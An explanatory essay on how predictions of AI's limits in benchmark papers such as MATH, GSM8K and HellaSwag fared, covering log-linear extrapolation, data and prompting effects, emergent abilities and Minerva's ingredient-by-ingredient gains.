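# Predictions of AI's limits in benchmark papers, and how they fared

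## What benchmark papers claim about the limits of AI

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. When researchers introduce one, they usually explain why its tasks are hard, and many also predict what solving them will require, such as larger models, new methods, or sometimes a different kind of AI. A limit prediction is a statement that some ability is out of reach of present methods or would need new ones. For example, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) expected in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that progress on competition mathematics would "likely need new algorithmic advancements".

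People outside the field tend to read benchmark papers' statements about AI's limits as predictions of where AI will stop improving. Developers reason in a similar way when they argue that a model is safe to release because it cannot cause a particular harm. Many predictions of limits are now old enough to check, but the latest score is not enough to judge them fairly, because the original wording often doesn't specify what would prove them wrong.

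### What is in a benchmark paper

The competition mathematics paper, for example, introduces MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school contests, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each problem has a worked solution and a single final answer in a standard format, so a program can mark a model's attempt by its final answer alone. Hendrycks and colleagues tested several sizes of OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the best of them got 6.9% right.

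For a human comparison, six university students each had an hour to do 20 of the problems by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. The comparison is rough, since one person's score of 40% on 20 questions has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, but it gives the reader some idea of what a good score would mean. The last element is a passage on what progress will require, often in the abstract and again in the conclusion.

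Those passages use several technical terms. A language model is a neural network, and its parameters are the numbers inside it that are adjusted during training. *Position* (Rogers and Luccioni, 2024) gives 340 million parameters for Google's BERT in 2018 and 540 billion for its PaLM in 2022, roughly a 1,600-fold increase. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict words across a huge body of text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017 that processes each word by drawing directly on other words in the text. Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, training data or computation without changing the method.

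A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are also indistinguishable but score well below the maximum. While it lasts, stagnation looks just like a limit, but it can end abruptly. Akhtar and colleagues note that a stagnant benchmark may start separating models again after a change of approach, such as the arrival of models that reason at length or use tools.

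### Four strengths of claim

Suppose researchers introduce a benchmark of 1,000 questions, each asking for the fastest journey through a set of railway timetables, and the best model answers 12% correctly. They could draw conclusions of very different strength from this result.

| Strength of claim | What the researchers might write | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Present models fail | "No model available today answers more than 12% of these questions." | A model of that date scoring higher under a better test |
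| Scaling is impractical | "At the present rate of improvement, no affordable model will reach 80%." | A larger model of the same kind reaching 80% at a price somebody pays |
| New algorithms are needed | "Reaching 80% will take new algorithms." | A model reaching 80% without a new algorithm |
| Impossible in principle | "A network that learns by predicting text cannot plan a journey, at any size." | One such network that does plan journeys, or an error in the proof |

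Suppose that a year later, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering scores 85%. The claim that models failed at the time of the paper is still true. So is the claim that scaling was impractical, if nobody reached that score by scaling. Whether new algorithms were needed depends on whether writing out reasoning counts as a new algorithm. Only the claim of impossibility is clearly in doubt, and a defender can still reply that the new model learned from more than text prediction. A headline saying that AI has beaten the test its makers thought impossible would not distinguish between these claims.

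The claim that present models fail depends on the conditions under which they were tested, though it looks like the safest of the four because it only reports a measurement. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by researchers at Apple in June 2025, found that the accuracy of language models on four kinds of puzzle collapsed once the puzzles grew large enough. A reply on the Alignment Forum, *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, traced part of the collapse to the choice of puzzles and limits on output length. The larger versions of one puzzle had no solution. Another, the Tower of Hanoi, takes 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, so 15 disks need 32,767 moves, more than any of the tested models had room to write out. At nine disks and above, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically remarked that the full list was too long, gave the correct general procedure, and then produced a wrong list. The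 models did fail, but these failures are weak evidence about whether they can reason.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. It estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Of the full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclose whether that mode was on. The median paper tested a model that trailed the best one then available by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This last figure relies heavily on estimated test dates, and in the 746 papers that give a date and have a rated model, the shortfall is about a third as large.

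A proof can establish that a task is impossible, but only for systems that meet the proof's premises. Quanta Magazine (2025) described a theorem by Binghui Peng and his colleagues about transformers with a single layer. Such a network cannot solve a certain kind of task that combines several pieces of information if it has fewer parameters than the number of bits needed to represent the questions. Modern language models have scores of layers, and Peng said that the proof was not easy to extend. Similarly, in the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a single-layer network cannot represent the function XOR ("one or the other but not both"), though networks with more layers can.

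Impossibility claims made without a proof often rest on a description of how the system works, such as that it "only predicts the next word". The philosophical survey *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this the Redescription Fallacy, because describing a system's operations in humble terms does not show that the system lacks some higher ability. The survey objects that such claims are sweeping and that no experiment could count against them. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* sets two requirements for accepting a fundamental limit. There must be either a theorem that applies to the real systems or a strong empirical trend, and there must also be a reason to think the limit will survive efforts to remove it. The second requirement is harder to meet, and it applies equally to the claim that new algorithms are needed.

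### How to score a limit prediction

To score a prediction fairly, we need its exact wording, including any conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues attached "if trends continue" to several of their statements about MATH. If accuracy starts to rise faster than before, the condition fails, and the prediction has not been shown wrong. But few people publish a conditional forecast unless they think the condition has a decent chance of holding, and readers take it that way. We should therefore judge both whether the conclusion followed from the trend and whether it was reasonable to expect the trend to continue.

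The scorer also has to choose a threshold, because phrases such as "strong performance" or "substantial progress" don't specify a number. The threshold usually comes from the human comparison. For MATH, it could be anything from 40% to 90%, depending on which student's score is used. The scorer should fix the number before looking up when models passed it, because otherwise they could choose one that makes the prediction look better or worse.

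The date of crossing is when a system first reached the threshold on the same test. The main worry about this date is contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data. Rogers and Luccioni cite a study in which GPT models did better on older benchmarks than on newer ones, which suggests that leaked questions had inflated some earlier results. A crossing is more convincing if the same model also does well on new problems of the same kind.

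Claims about AI's limits would also be easier to check if they had deadlines. In its annual *Predictions*, the State of AI Report grades its own forecasts about the industry. Every prediction names an event, a threshold and a deadline about a year away, and nobody edits the wording afterwards. For 2025, the report recorded 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses. The nearest thing to a deadline in the MATH paper is "the foreseeable future". Without a date, a claim that AI cannot do something can be proved wrong but never finally confirmed, so the most one can say in its favour is how long it has held so far.

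The last thing to record is what had changed by the time a model passed the predicted limit. This is difficult to score because developers rarely change one thing at a time. Rogers and Luccioni note that many of the best-known models grew in parameters and training data together, so nobody can say which did more. Release reports do not settle the question either. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights and examined what evidence they gave that each new part helped. It found 73 claims of architectural or training novelty in 28 of the reports and none in the other 12. There is reason to doubt that such novelty brings improvement, since an earlier group of researchers put many proposed modifications of the transformer into one shared program and found that most brought no gain. Developers of models with downloadable weights also publish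 the most. When companies keep their methods private, outsiders often have to infer what changed from a blog post.

### What counts as a new algorithm

Even complete records would not settle whether a benchmark "needed new algorithms", because people who study AI progress define "algorithm" differently. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) counts changes to architectures, optimization methods and software frameworks, but not chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write intermediate steps before its answer), improvements to fine-tuning, or search. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), by contrast, lists prompting, fine-tuning and the use of external tools as "post-training algorithms". It adds that many of them raise a benchmark score more than a fivefold increase in training computation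 would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would.

The research group Epoch AI, on its page *AI software progress*, says that people often use "algorithmic progress" for gains from algorithms, data quality and training techniques together. Another Epoch article, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, calls the term "probably a bit of a misnomer", since better data may account for most of the gain. In the MATH paper, Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained a version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters on a large collection of mathematics exercises, and it scored 5.4%. A GPT-3 model 130 times larger, not pretrained on those exercises, scored 5.2%. The smaller model also read numbers one digit at a time, so the exercises may not explain the whole effect. But if a new training set can raise scores as much as a 130-fold increase in size, then the impracticality of scaling does not imply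 that new algorithms are needed, because better data could also bring improvement.

The term "new algorithm" can refer narrowly to a new architecture or learning principle, or more broadly to any change of method, including different prompts, training data, or tools around the model.

An Epoch AI article compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. Their algorithms do not look very different, although DeepSeek-V3 activates only part of its network for each word and uses other variants of attention, the mechanism that connects words in a transformer. Yet the article's best guess is that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year (with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold), which would be a millionfold over six years. One reason may be that a few inventions save more computation as models grow. *On the Origin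 of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain it measures to two changes, the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of data. Its experiments were small and it extrapolates their results across about five orders of magnitude, so the exact shares are uncertain. Beren Millidge makes a compatible argument in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), that from 2022 to 2024 developers mostly scaled up models and improved their data, while core training methods and architectures stayed essentially the same.

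In the broad sense, "this will need new algorithms" is almost impossible to get wrong, because developers always change something between successive models, so there will be a new method to point to whenever the benchmark falls. In the narrow sense, the prediction could easily be wrong, because there have been few new architectures or learning principles, and a benchmark could fall without one. Papers usually don't specify which sense they mean, and the wording can shift within one paper. The abstract of the MATH paper refers to "algorithmic advancements", while its conclusion refers to "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs", which sounds much narrower. It makes sense to score such a prediction in both senses, because one that holds only in the broad sense gives readers very little information.

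The boundary between the senses is also unclear. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, is decades old as a principle, but its large-scale use to train language models to reason is recent. It could fit either sense, and whether some predictions were right depends on which one is chosen.

### Has anyone counted?

No systematic count of limit predictions and their outcomes appears to exist as of December 2026. There are several large studies nearby.

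The closest study in scale is *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used a language model to sift almost 250,000 papers and found 14,648 that discuss limitations of large language models. The share of language-model papers that dealt with limitations rose from about a tenth in early 2022 to about a third by 2025. This tracks what researchers were paying attention to, but not which papers predicted that a limitation would last, or whether it did. Gringras and Salahshoor examine the wording of claims more closely, but they did not rerun any of the tests on newer models, so their audit cannot show how many of the conclusions about "AI" have since become false. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on benchmarks for a different purpose, to assess whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure.

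Akhtar and colleagues looked at outcomes for 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. "High" starts at 0.7, which requires a gap of at most about 0.6 standard errors. As Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, five models that all do equally badly would also meet this threshold, so the 29 benchmarks are not necessarily solved. The study does not compare its results with what the benchmarks' creators had predicted.

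Properly counting how often these predictions held would require selecting benchmark papers without regard to how the benchmarks fared, then extracting and scoring every prediction about AI's limits. Until somebody does this, the evidence consists of individual cases. The best-known cases are probably not typical, since a prediction that failed within a year makes a better story than one that held.

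## Predictions made by extending a scaling curve

Some predictions of AI's limits are numerical. Researchers test models of several sizes, plot the scores against the logarithm of model size, and extend a straight line through the points to the score they care about. This is called log-linear extrapolation. If the line reaches that score only at an impractically large size, the researchers conclude that scaling will not be enough and that the method has to change.

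Let S be the score of the largest model tested, N its number of parameters, and b the points gained for each tenfold increase in parameters. A target score T then requires N × 10^((T − S)/b) parameters. Because the slope b is in the denominator of the exponent, a modest error in it can change the answer by many orders of magnitude. The slope is also the least certain quantity, because it is estimated from small differences between a few scores.

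Three well-known benchmark papers made forecasts of this kind between 2019 and 2021, for competition mathematics, school word problems and common-sense sentence completion. Models had passed all three target scores by October 2022.

### Competition mathematics: 10^35 parameters

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that models would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40% on the MATH benchmark, "assuming a log-linear scaling trend". They did not show the calculation, so the one below is a reconstruction from their results.

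"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" tested four sizes of GPT-2, each trained first on extra mathematics exercises and then on MATH's own training problems. The scores were 5.4% at 0.1 billion parameters, 6.2% at 0.3 billion, 6.4% at 0.7 billion and 6.9% at 1.5 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, size grows 15-fold, or 1.18 tenfold increases, and the score rises by 1.5 points, which is about 1.28 points per tenfold increase. Gaining the remaining 33.1 points to reach 40% would therefore take about 26 more tenfold increases, and 1.5 billion times 10^26 is a little over 10^35 parameters. This matches the published figure, which suggests that the paper used a similar calculation.

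It takes very little to move the result. The table below reruns the calculation with different inputs or a different curve.

| Basis of the calculation | Parameters needed for 40% |
|---|---|
| Smallest and largest GPT-2, as published | 10^35 |
| Best-fitting line through all four GPT-2 models | 10^36 |
| Largest GPT-2 scores 7.9% instead of 6.9% | 10^24 |
| Largest GPT-2 scores 5.9% instead of 6.9% | 10^89 |
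| Two GPT-3 models given eight solved examples and no fine-tuning (3.0% at 13 billion, 5.2% at 175 billion) | 10^29 |
| S-shaped (logistic) curve through the smallest and largest GPT-2 | 10^19 |

One percentage point is 50 of the 5,000 problems in the test set, so 50 more correct answers would have lowered the forecast by a factor of a hundred billion.

The likely size of such an error depends on the number of problems. With 5,000 problems, a score of 6.9% has a standard error of 0.36 points, and a score of 5.4% has one of 0.32. If the two errors are independent, the 1.5-point gain has a standard error of 0.48 points and a 95% interval from 0.56 to 2.44 points. The formula gives 10^79 parameters for the low end of that interval and 10^25 for the high end. A score of 7.9% would mean a gain of 2.5 points, just outside the interval. The true interval is probably somewhat narrower because both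 models answered the same problems, but this calculation leaves out the variation between fine-tuning runs, which the paper does not report.

So the exponent in "10^35" carries almost no information. Hendrycks and colleagues were still right to conclude that bigger versions of the same models were not the way to 40%, because every parameter count in the table is impractical. Even 10^19 parameters is about 57 million times the size of the largest GPT-3. A perfect statistical analysis in 2021 would have given a huge range but supported the same conclusion.

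Google's Minerva passed 40% in June 2022, fifteen months after the paper appeared. It had 540 billion parameters and scored 33.6% with a single attempt at each problem, or 50.3% when it submitted its most common answer from many attempts. The forecast parameter count was too high by a factor of about 2 × 10^23, far more than any of the alternative fits can explain, so most of the error must come from something the extrapolation treated as constant.

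### School word problems: 10^16 parameters

GSM8K is an easier mathematics benchmark, with 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and judged that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes, up to 175 billion parameters, and gave them a calculator. "Assuming a log-linear trend", they estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to score 80%, though they called this extrapolation naive.

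The paper's 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6%, so reaching 80% at 10^16 parameters would require gaining 59.4 points over 6.2 tenfold increases in size, or about 9.5 points per increase. At that rate, the 175-billion-parameter model would score roughly 35%. This slope is more than seven times as steep as the one for MATH, which is the main reason the two forecasts differ by 19 orders of magnitude.

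Cobbe and colleagues' next experiment added a verifier, a second model trained to estimate whether a proposed solution is correct. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier picked one. With the verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain they equated with a 30-fold increase in size. The forecast of 10^16 parameters was therefore about one method, which the same paper went on to improve, and it is unfair to read it as a claim that language models could not learn school arithmetic.

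The first score above 80% seems to have come about eight months later, in June 2022, when Yifei Li and colleagues reported 83.2% in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*. They used OpenAI's code-davinci-002 and a verifier that also checked individual steps. OpenAI did not publish that model's size. If it had 175 billion parameters, like the largest GPT-3, the forecast was too high by a factor of about 57,000.

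*TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) later reached 81.5% with much smaller models: a 1.3-billion-parameter model and a verifier of the same size. Their combined 2.6 billion parameters are nearly four million times fewer than 10^16. The paper gives 34 billion parameters as the smallest size that had previously broken 80%, although its own comparison also lists a pair of 7-billion-parameter models at 84.7%.

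The small models had a lot of help. Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a much more capable OpenAI model, to write 12.3 million practice problems modelled on GSM8K's training set, each with a solution in Python. They estimated the cost at about $3,600. They removed problems that were too short or contained no numbers, and programs that would not run, but did not check whether the remaining solutions were right. Training on these problems raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 44.6% to 68.2%. The verifier, which chose among 48 attempts at each problem, added the other 13 points.

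GPT-3.5 scored 77.4%, so the two small models together outscored the model that had generated their training data. This is evidence about how small a model can be and still have the ability, but much weaker evidence about how small a model could learn it without such data, since GPT-3.5 had to be trained first.

When another model writes the training data, test questions may leak into it. Liu and colleagues searched for 13-word runs shared with the test set and found them in only 22 of 11 million distinct training questions, though they acknowledged that this method misses paraphrases. Their model also scored 75.6% on SVAMP, a separate set of arithmetic problems designed to be hard for models that rely on familiar wording.

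The results in *TinyGSM* also show how a change of data affects a scaling line. Before adding verifiers, Liu and colleagues got 63.1% from a model with 125 million parameters and 68.2% from the one with 1.3 billion. That is about 5 points per tenfold increase in parameters, a flatter slope than the 9.5 implied by the original GSM8K forecast, but the whole line was far higher. The 125-million-parameter model scored three times as high as the 2021 GPT-3 model that was 48 times its size. Extrapolating from the earlier line could not have predicted this, because its slope measures only the effect of making the model larger while using the same data.

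Cobbe and colleagues' second forecast in the same passage has held up better. They judged that the 175-billion-parameter model would probably need at least a hundred times more training data to reach 80%, but warned that data was even harder to extrapolate than size. TinyGSM has about 1,600 times as many problems as GSM8K's training set. The models are different, so this is not a direct test of the forecast, but the forecast did point in a useful direction.

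### Sentence completion: a billion GPU-hours

The oldest of the three forecasts was about computation instead of parameters. In the HellaSwag benchmark, a model is given the start of a description or how-to article and picks the real continuation from four options, so guessing scores 25%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reported 95.6% accuracy for humans and 47.3% for the best model, BERT-Large.

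Zellers and colleagues then estimated how much pretraining it would take to close the gap to human accuracy, measured in hours on an RTX 2080 Ti, a fast graphics card (GPU) of the time. Developers had reported some training times for Google's TPU chips, so Zellers and colleagues converted these to GPU-hours using a model of how quickly each chip can load data, and called the result a rough estimate. Their extended line reached human accuracy at 10^9 GPU-hours, or over 100,000 years on a single card, assuming that neither algorithms nor computers improved.

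Most of the gap closed in under ten weeks, and the rest took three years. The leaderboard that Zellers and colleagues maintained dates BERT-Large's result to May 19, 2019. On July 25, Facebook's RoBERTa scored 85.2%, closing 78% of the gap to human accuracy. In October 2022, *Task Compass* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported 95.94%, just above the human score, from an ensemble of three fine-tuned models with 567 million parameters each. That same month, *Two is Better than Many?* (Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues, 2022) reported 95.57% from a single model, 0.03 points below the human score. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 95.3% when given ten examples and no fine-tuning.

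A billion GPU-hours may have been a fairly good guess about computation that only seemed unaffordable. Converting it to operations requires assuming a speed for the card. An RTX 2080 Ti peaks at about 13.4 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and about 108 trillion on its specialised circuits for neural networks, though real training runs achieve only part of any peak. The last column compares each total with GPT-4's training, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, an estimate it labels as low-precision.

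| Assumed speed of the card | Operations in 10^9 hours | Multiple of GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the 32-bit peak | 1.5 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| 32-bit peak | 4.8 × 10^25 | 2.3 |
| 30% of the specialised peak | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5.5 |
| Specialised peak | 3.9 × 10^26 | 18 |

By this comparison the forecast looks impressive. OpenAI used roughly the amount of computation that Zellers and colleagues had predicted, and got almost exactly the predicted score. Running 10^9 card-hours in one year takes about 114,000 cards, which would cost $114 million at the launch price of $999 each, before electricity, buildings and networking. A large company could have paid that in 2019, though a university laboratory could not.

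The agreement is probably a coincidence, however, because the models that first reached human accuracy took far less computation to train than GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues started from DeBERTaV3-Large. *DeBERTaV3* (2021) reports that the model was trained for 500,000 steps on batches of about 8,000 sequences. If each sequence had 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), that is about 2 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 7 × 10^21 operations. The rule ignores a small helper network used in training and counts some parameters that need little computation, so it could be off by a factor of about two. At the card's peak 32-bit speed, that would take about 145,000 GPU-hours, roughly 7,000 times fewer than the forecast.

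Zellers and colleagues could reply to this that their prediction excluded algorithmic improvements, and that they had named better pretraining objectives as one possible kind. DeBERTaV3 has a different objective from BERT, as it learns to spot words that another network has swapped in. Ghosal and colleagues found that, under the same standard fine-tuning method, RoBERTa-Large scored 81.7% and DeBERTa-Large 94.7%, which gives some idea of how much such changes helped.

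RoBERTa's score is harder to explain away, because the model kept BERT's architecture and the main change was longer training on about ten times as much text. Comparing its gain with the forecast requires another reconstruction. Google trained BERT-Large on 64 TPU chips for four days, or about 6,100 chip-hours. If one chip-hour counts as one GPU-hour and the forecast line passes through BERT-Large's score, the line climbs 48.3 points over 5.2 tenfold increases in computation, a little over 9 points each. RoBERTa's training took roughly 16 to 50 times as much computation as BERT-Large's, so the line would put RoBERTa between 58% and 63%, but it scored 85.2%.

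Part of that surprise may be because the benchmark's wrong answers were selected to fool BERT. The extrapolated curve still failed within ten weeks, because of a change that most people would call scaling.

### Why the lines misled

The three forecasts and the models that overtook them are as follows.

| Benchmark and target | Forecast | First model past the target | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
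| HellaSwag, 95.6% | 10^9 GPU-hours (May 2019) | Ensemble based on DeBERTaV3-Large, 95.94% (October 2022) | About 1.5 × 10^5 GPU-hours of pretraining; three models of 0.57 billion parameters |
| MATH, 40% | 10^35 parameters (March 2021) | Minerva with majority voting, 50.3% (June 2022) | 540 billion parameters |
| GSM8K, 80% | 10^16 parameters (October 2021) | code-davinci-002 with a verifier, 83.2% (June 2022) | Size not published; 2.6 billion parameters sufficed by 2023 |

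All three lines rest on few models over a short range. The MATH line is based on models spanning 1.2 tenfold increases in size and extends over another 26, about 22 times the range of the evidence. The GSM8K line is better supported, because its models cover a nearly 60-fold range, or 1.8 tenfold increases, and it extends over another 4.8. The slope of the HellaSwag line also mixes several effects, because its "known models" came from different developers and differed in design and training text as well as in computation.

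The MATH scores were also close to the floor. GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters solved about 15% of the easiest problems and 4% of the hardest. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave a model with 0.7 billion parameters entire worked solutions with only the final answers removed, it still got only about 40% right. A model that often cannot give the answer after seeing the rest of the solution is failing for reasons that have little to do with competition mathematics. Differences between scores of 5.4% and 6.9% may therefore reflect better guessing or tidier formatting as much as better problem-solving, and there is no good reason to expect the same slope once a model starts to solve problems.

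A straight line is the wrong shape for a score that has to stay between 0% and 100%. The MATH line gives negative scores below about 6,000 parameters and scores above 100% beyond about 10^82. An S-shaped curve stays within the limits. It is flat near the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the top, so a straight line fitted to low scores will make the target look much too far away. Switching to an S-curve lowers the MATH estimate from 10^35 parameters to 10^19. It makes little difference for GSM8K, where the scores were already well above zero. An S-curve through the 6-billion-parameter model's 20.6% and the implied 35% for the largest model reaches 80% at about 2.5 × 10^15 parameters, a quarter of the published figure.

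The largest errors came from assuming that the training data and the form of the answer would stay fixed. Extra exercises raised scores on MATH about as much as a 130-fold increase in model size, and the practice problems in TinyGSM also raised scores. A scaling curve that holds the data constant leaves out such gains.

The form of the answer also affected scores. Hendrycks and colleagues had their models give the final answer directly by default. When they had the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 write out a full solution first, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, and they suggested that early mistakes were throwing off the later steps. Cobbe and colleagues found the opposite on GSM8K's easier problems, where a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when trained to answer directly.

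Hendrycks and colleagues noted that having models write out solutions might raise accuracy once those solutions no longer confused the models, but their extrapolation did not account for this. A log-linear fit has no term for a technique that hurts small models and helps large ones, as chain of thought turned out to do.

### Emergent abilities, and how predictable scores are

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected many tasks on which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If abilities generally arrive this way, extending the flat part of the curve will not predict the rise.

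Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and only a correct final answer earns credit. The score is then p^10, so a steady improvement in p from 0.75 to 0.91 raises the score from 5.6% to 39%, which is about the MATH target. When they switched to measures that give partial credit, much of the suddenness went away.

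The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, at least about how to judge predictions of limits. On either view, low scores on an all-or-nothing test are a poor guide to how larger models will score on it. They differ on what a forecaster could do about it. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the forecaster could often extrapolate a smoother underlying quantity instead, such as the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. But people usually care about the final answer, and a small error in forecasting p becomes a large one in p^10. A smooth measure also does not help if a new way of answering changes p itself.

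Extrapolation works in some conditions. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen extrapolated scores over one tenfold increase in training computation. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average over a collection of hard tasks and 18 for individual tasks. Averaging helps because scores on different tasks rise suddenly at different model sizes, and these rises partly cancel out. The extrapolations for HellaSwag, MATH and GSM8K were each for a single benchmark and extended well beyond one tenfold increase.

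Later work also found that scores on single tasks are hard to predict from scale. For *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data on how task scores change with scale and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up, such as using different validation data, could completely change the trend.

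Epoch AI has tested the relationship in the opposite direction, by estimating a model's training computation from its scores. It fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark and takes the median estimate across all of them. For held-out models whose training computation was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is very accurate compared with the other predictions in this section, but the method has advantages that the benchmark papers lacked. It combines several benchmarks, and most of the models come from a similar period, have similar efficiency and score well above the floor. Epoch AI excludes reasoning models because the computation they use while answering may change the relationship.

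OpenAI had similar advantages when it forecast GPT-4's performance before training had finished. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it predicted the model's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It extrapolated the logarithm of the success rate, and it trained the small models with the same methods as the large one. These conditions were about as favourable to extrapolation as one could ask for.

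## What closed the gap, and whether it was a new algorithm

Between March 2021 and June 2022, the best score on MATH rose from 6.9% to 50.3%. The extrapolation to 10^35 parameters held the training text and the form of the answer fixed, but Google's Minerva changed both. Minerva is a useful example because its developers added most of its ingredients one at a time and reported the scores for three model sizes.

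### Minerva, one ingredient at a time

Minerva uses the same network as Google's earlier PaLM. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) continued training finished PaLM models to predict text, using 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They cleaned the web pages while keeping the formulas intact. At test time, the models were given the same four solved problems and then wrote out their own solution. The voting scores come from a majority vote over 64 or 256 solutions to each problem.

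| Parameters | PaLM | After mathematical text | With voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The PaLM column is a rough test of what scaling could do without new training text. The largest PaLM has 360 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 in the MATH paper. At that size, the trend line behind the 10^35 forecast gives about 10.2%; PaLM scored 8.8%. The comparison is loose because GPT-2 had trained on MATH's own problems and PaLM had not. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have been roughly right about what a much bigger model of the same kind would score. A line through the smallest and largest PaLM is steeper, but doesn't reach 40% until about 3 × 10^19 parameters.

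For the largest model, training on mathematical text added 25 points and voting added another 17. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the dataset the main novelty of their paper. Some of the 25 points may come from the additional training rather than the mathematical content. Separating the two effects would require training PaLM on the same amount of additional ordinary text. The gain from mathematical text also depends on the test. On the school word problems of GSM8K, this training raised the largest model's score only from 56.5% to 58.8%, while voting added almost 20 points.

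The 62-billion-parameter Minerva passed 40% with about a third as many parameters as GPT-3, so reaching the target did not require a larger model than those of 2021. Size still mattered, since the smallest Minerva reached only 25.4% with every other ingredient. The smallest PaLM scored 1.5%. Increasing only the size added 7.3 points, and training only on more mathematical text added 12.6. Doing both added 32.1 points, about 12 more than the sum of the separate gains, and those extra points cannot be uniquely divided between scaling and data.

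Lewkowycz and colleagues also checked whether Minerva had memorised the answers. For the 100 correctly solved problems with the strongest majorities, they inspected the 250 most similar passages in the web data and found none of the problems there. When they reworded 20 problems or changed the numbers, accuracy showed no clear drop. These checks are small, but they make wholesale copying unlikely. In a hand-checked sample from the 62-billion-parameter model, about 8% of correct answers had faulty solutions, rising to 30% at the hardest level.

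### Why written-out steps failed in 2021 and worked in 2022

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so if it has to answer at once, a hard problem gets no more computation than an easy one. In chain of thought, the model first writes out intermediate results, which later tokens can build on.

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same reason for trying written solutions, but the method lowered GPT-2's score from 6.9% to 5.3%. The drop is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

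In the earlier example of a ten-step problem, GPT-2's 5.3% corresponds to getting each step right with probability 0.745. Matching the 6.9% from direct answers would take only 0.765, so the method may have been close to working. Real solutions vary in length and models can recover from some errors, so the exact values mean little. But when success depends on the product of many steps' probabilities, a method can look useless just before it starts to help.

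Having models write out their steps improved results on easier problems within a year. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) compared prompts whose examples gave only answers with prompts whose examples included worked steps. On GSM8K, the worked steps raised the largest PaLM model's score from about 18% to 57%, with no further training. The paper suggests that the method helps most when the task needs several steps of reasoning, the model is large, and scores otherwise improve only slightly with model size.

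In their MATH forecast, Hendrycks and colleagues took a flat curve as a sign that the field needed new algorithms. But if the chain-of-thought paper is right, a simple change of prompt is most likely to work when the curve is flat on a multi-step task.

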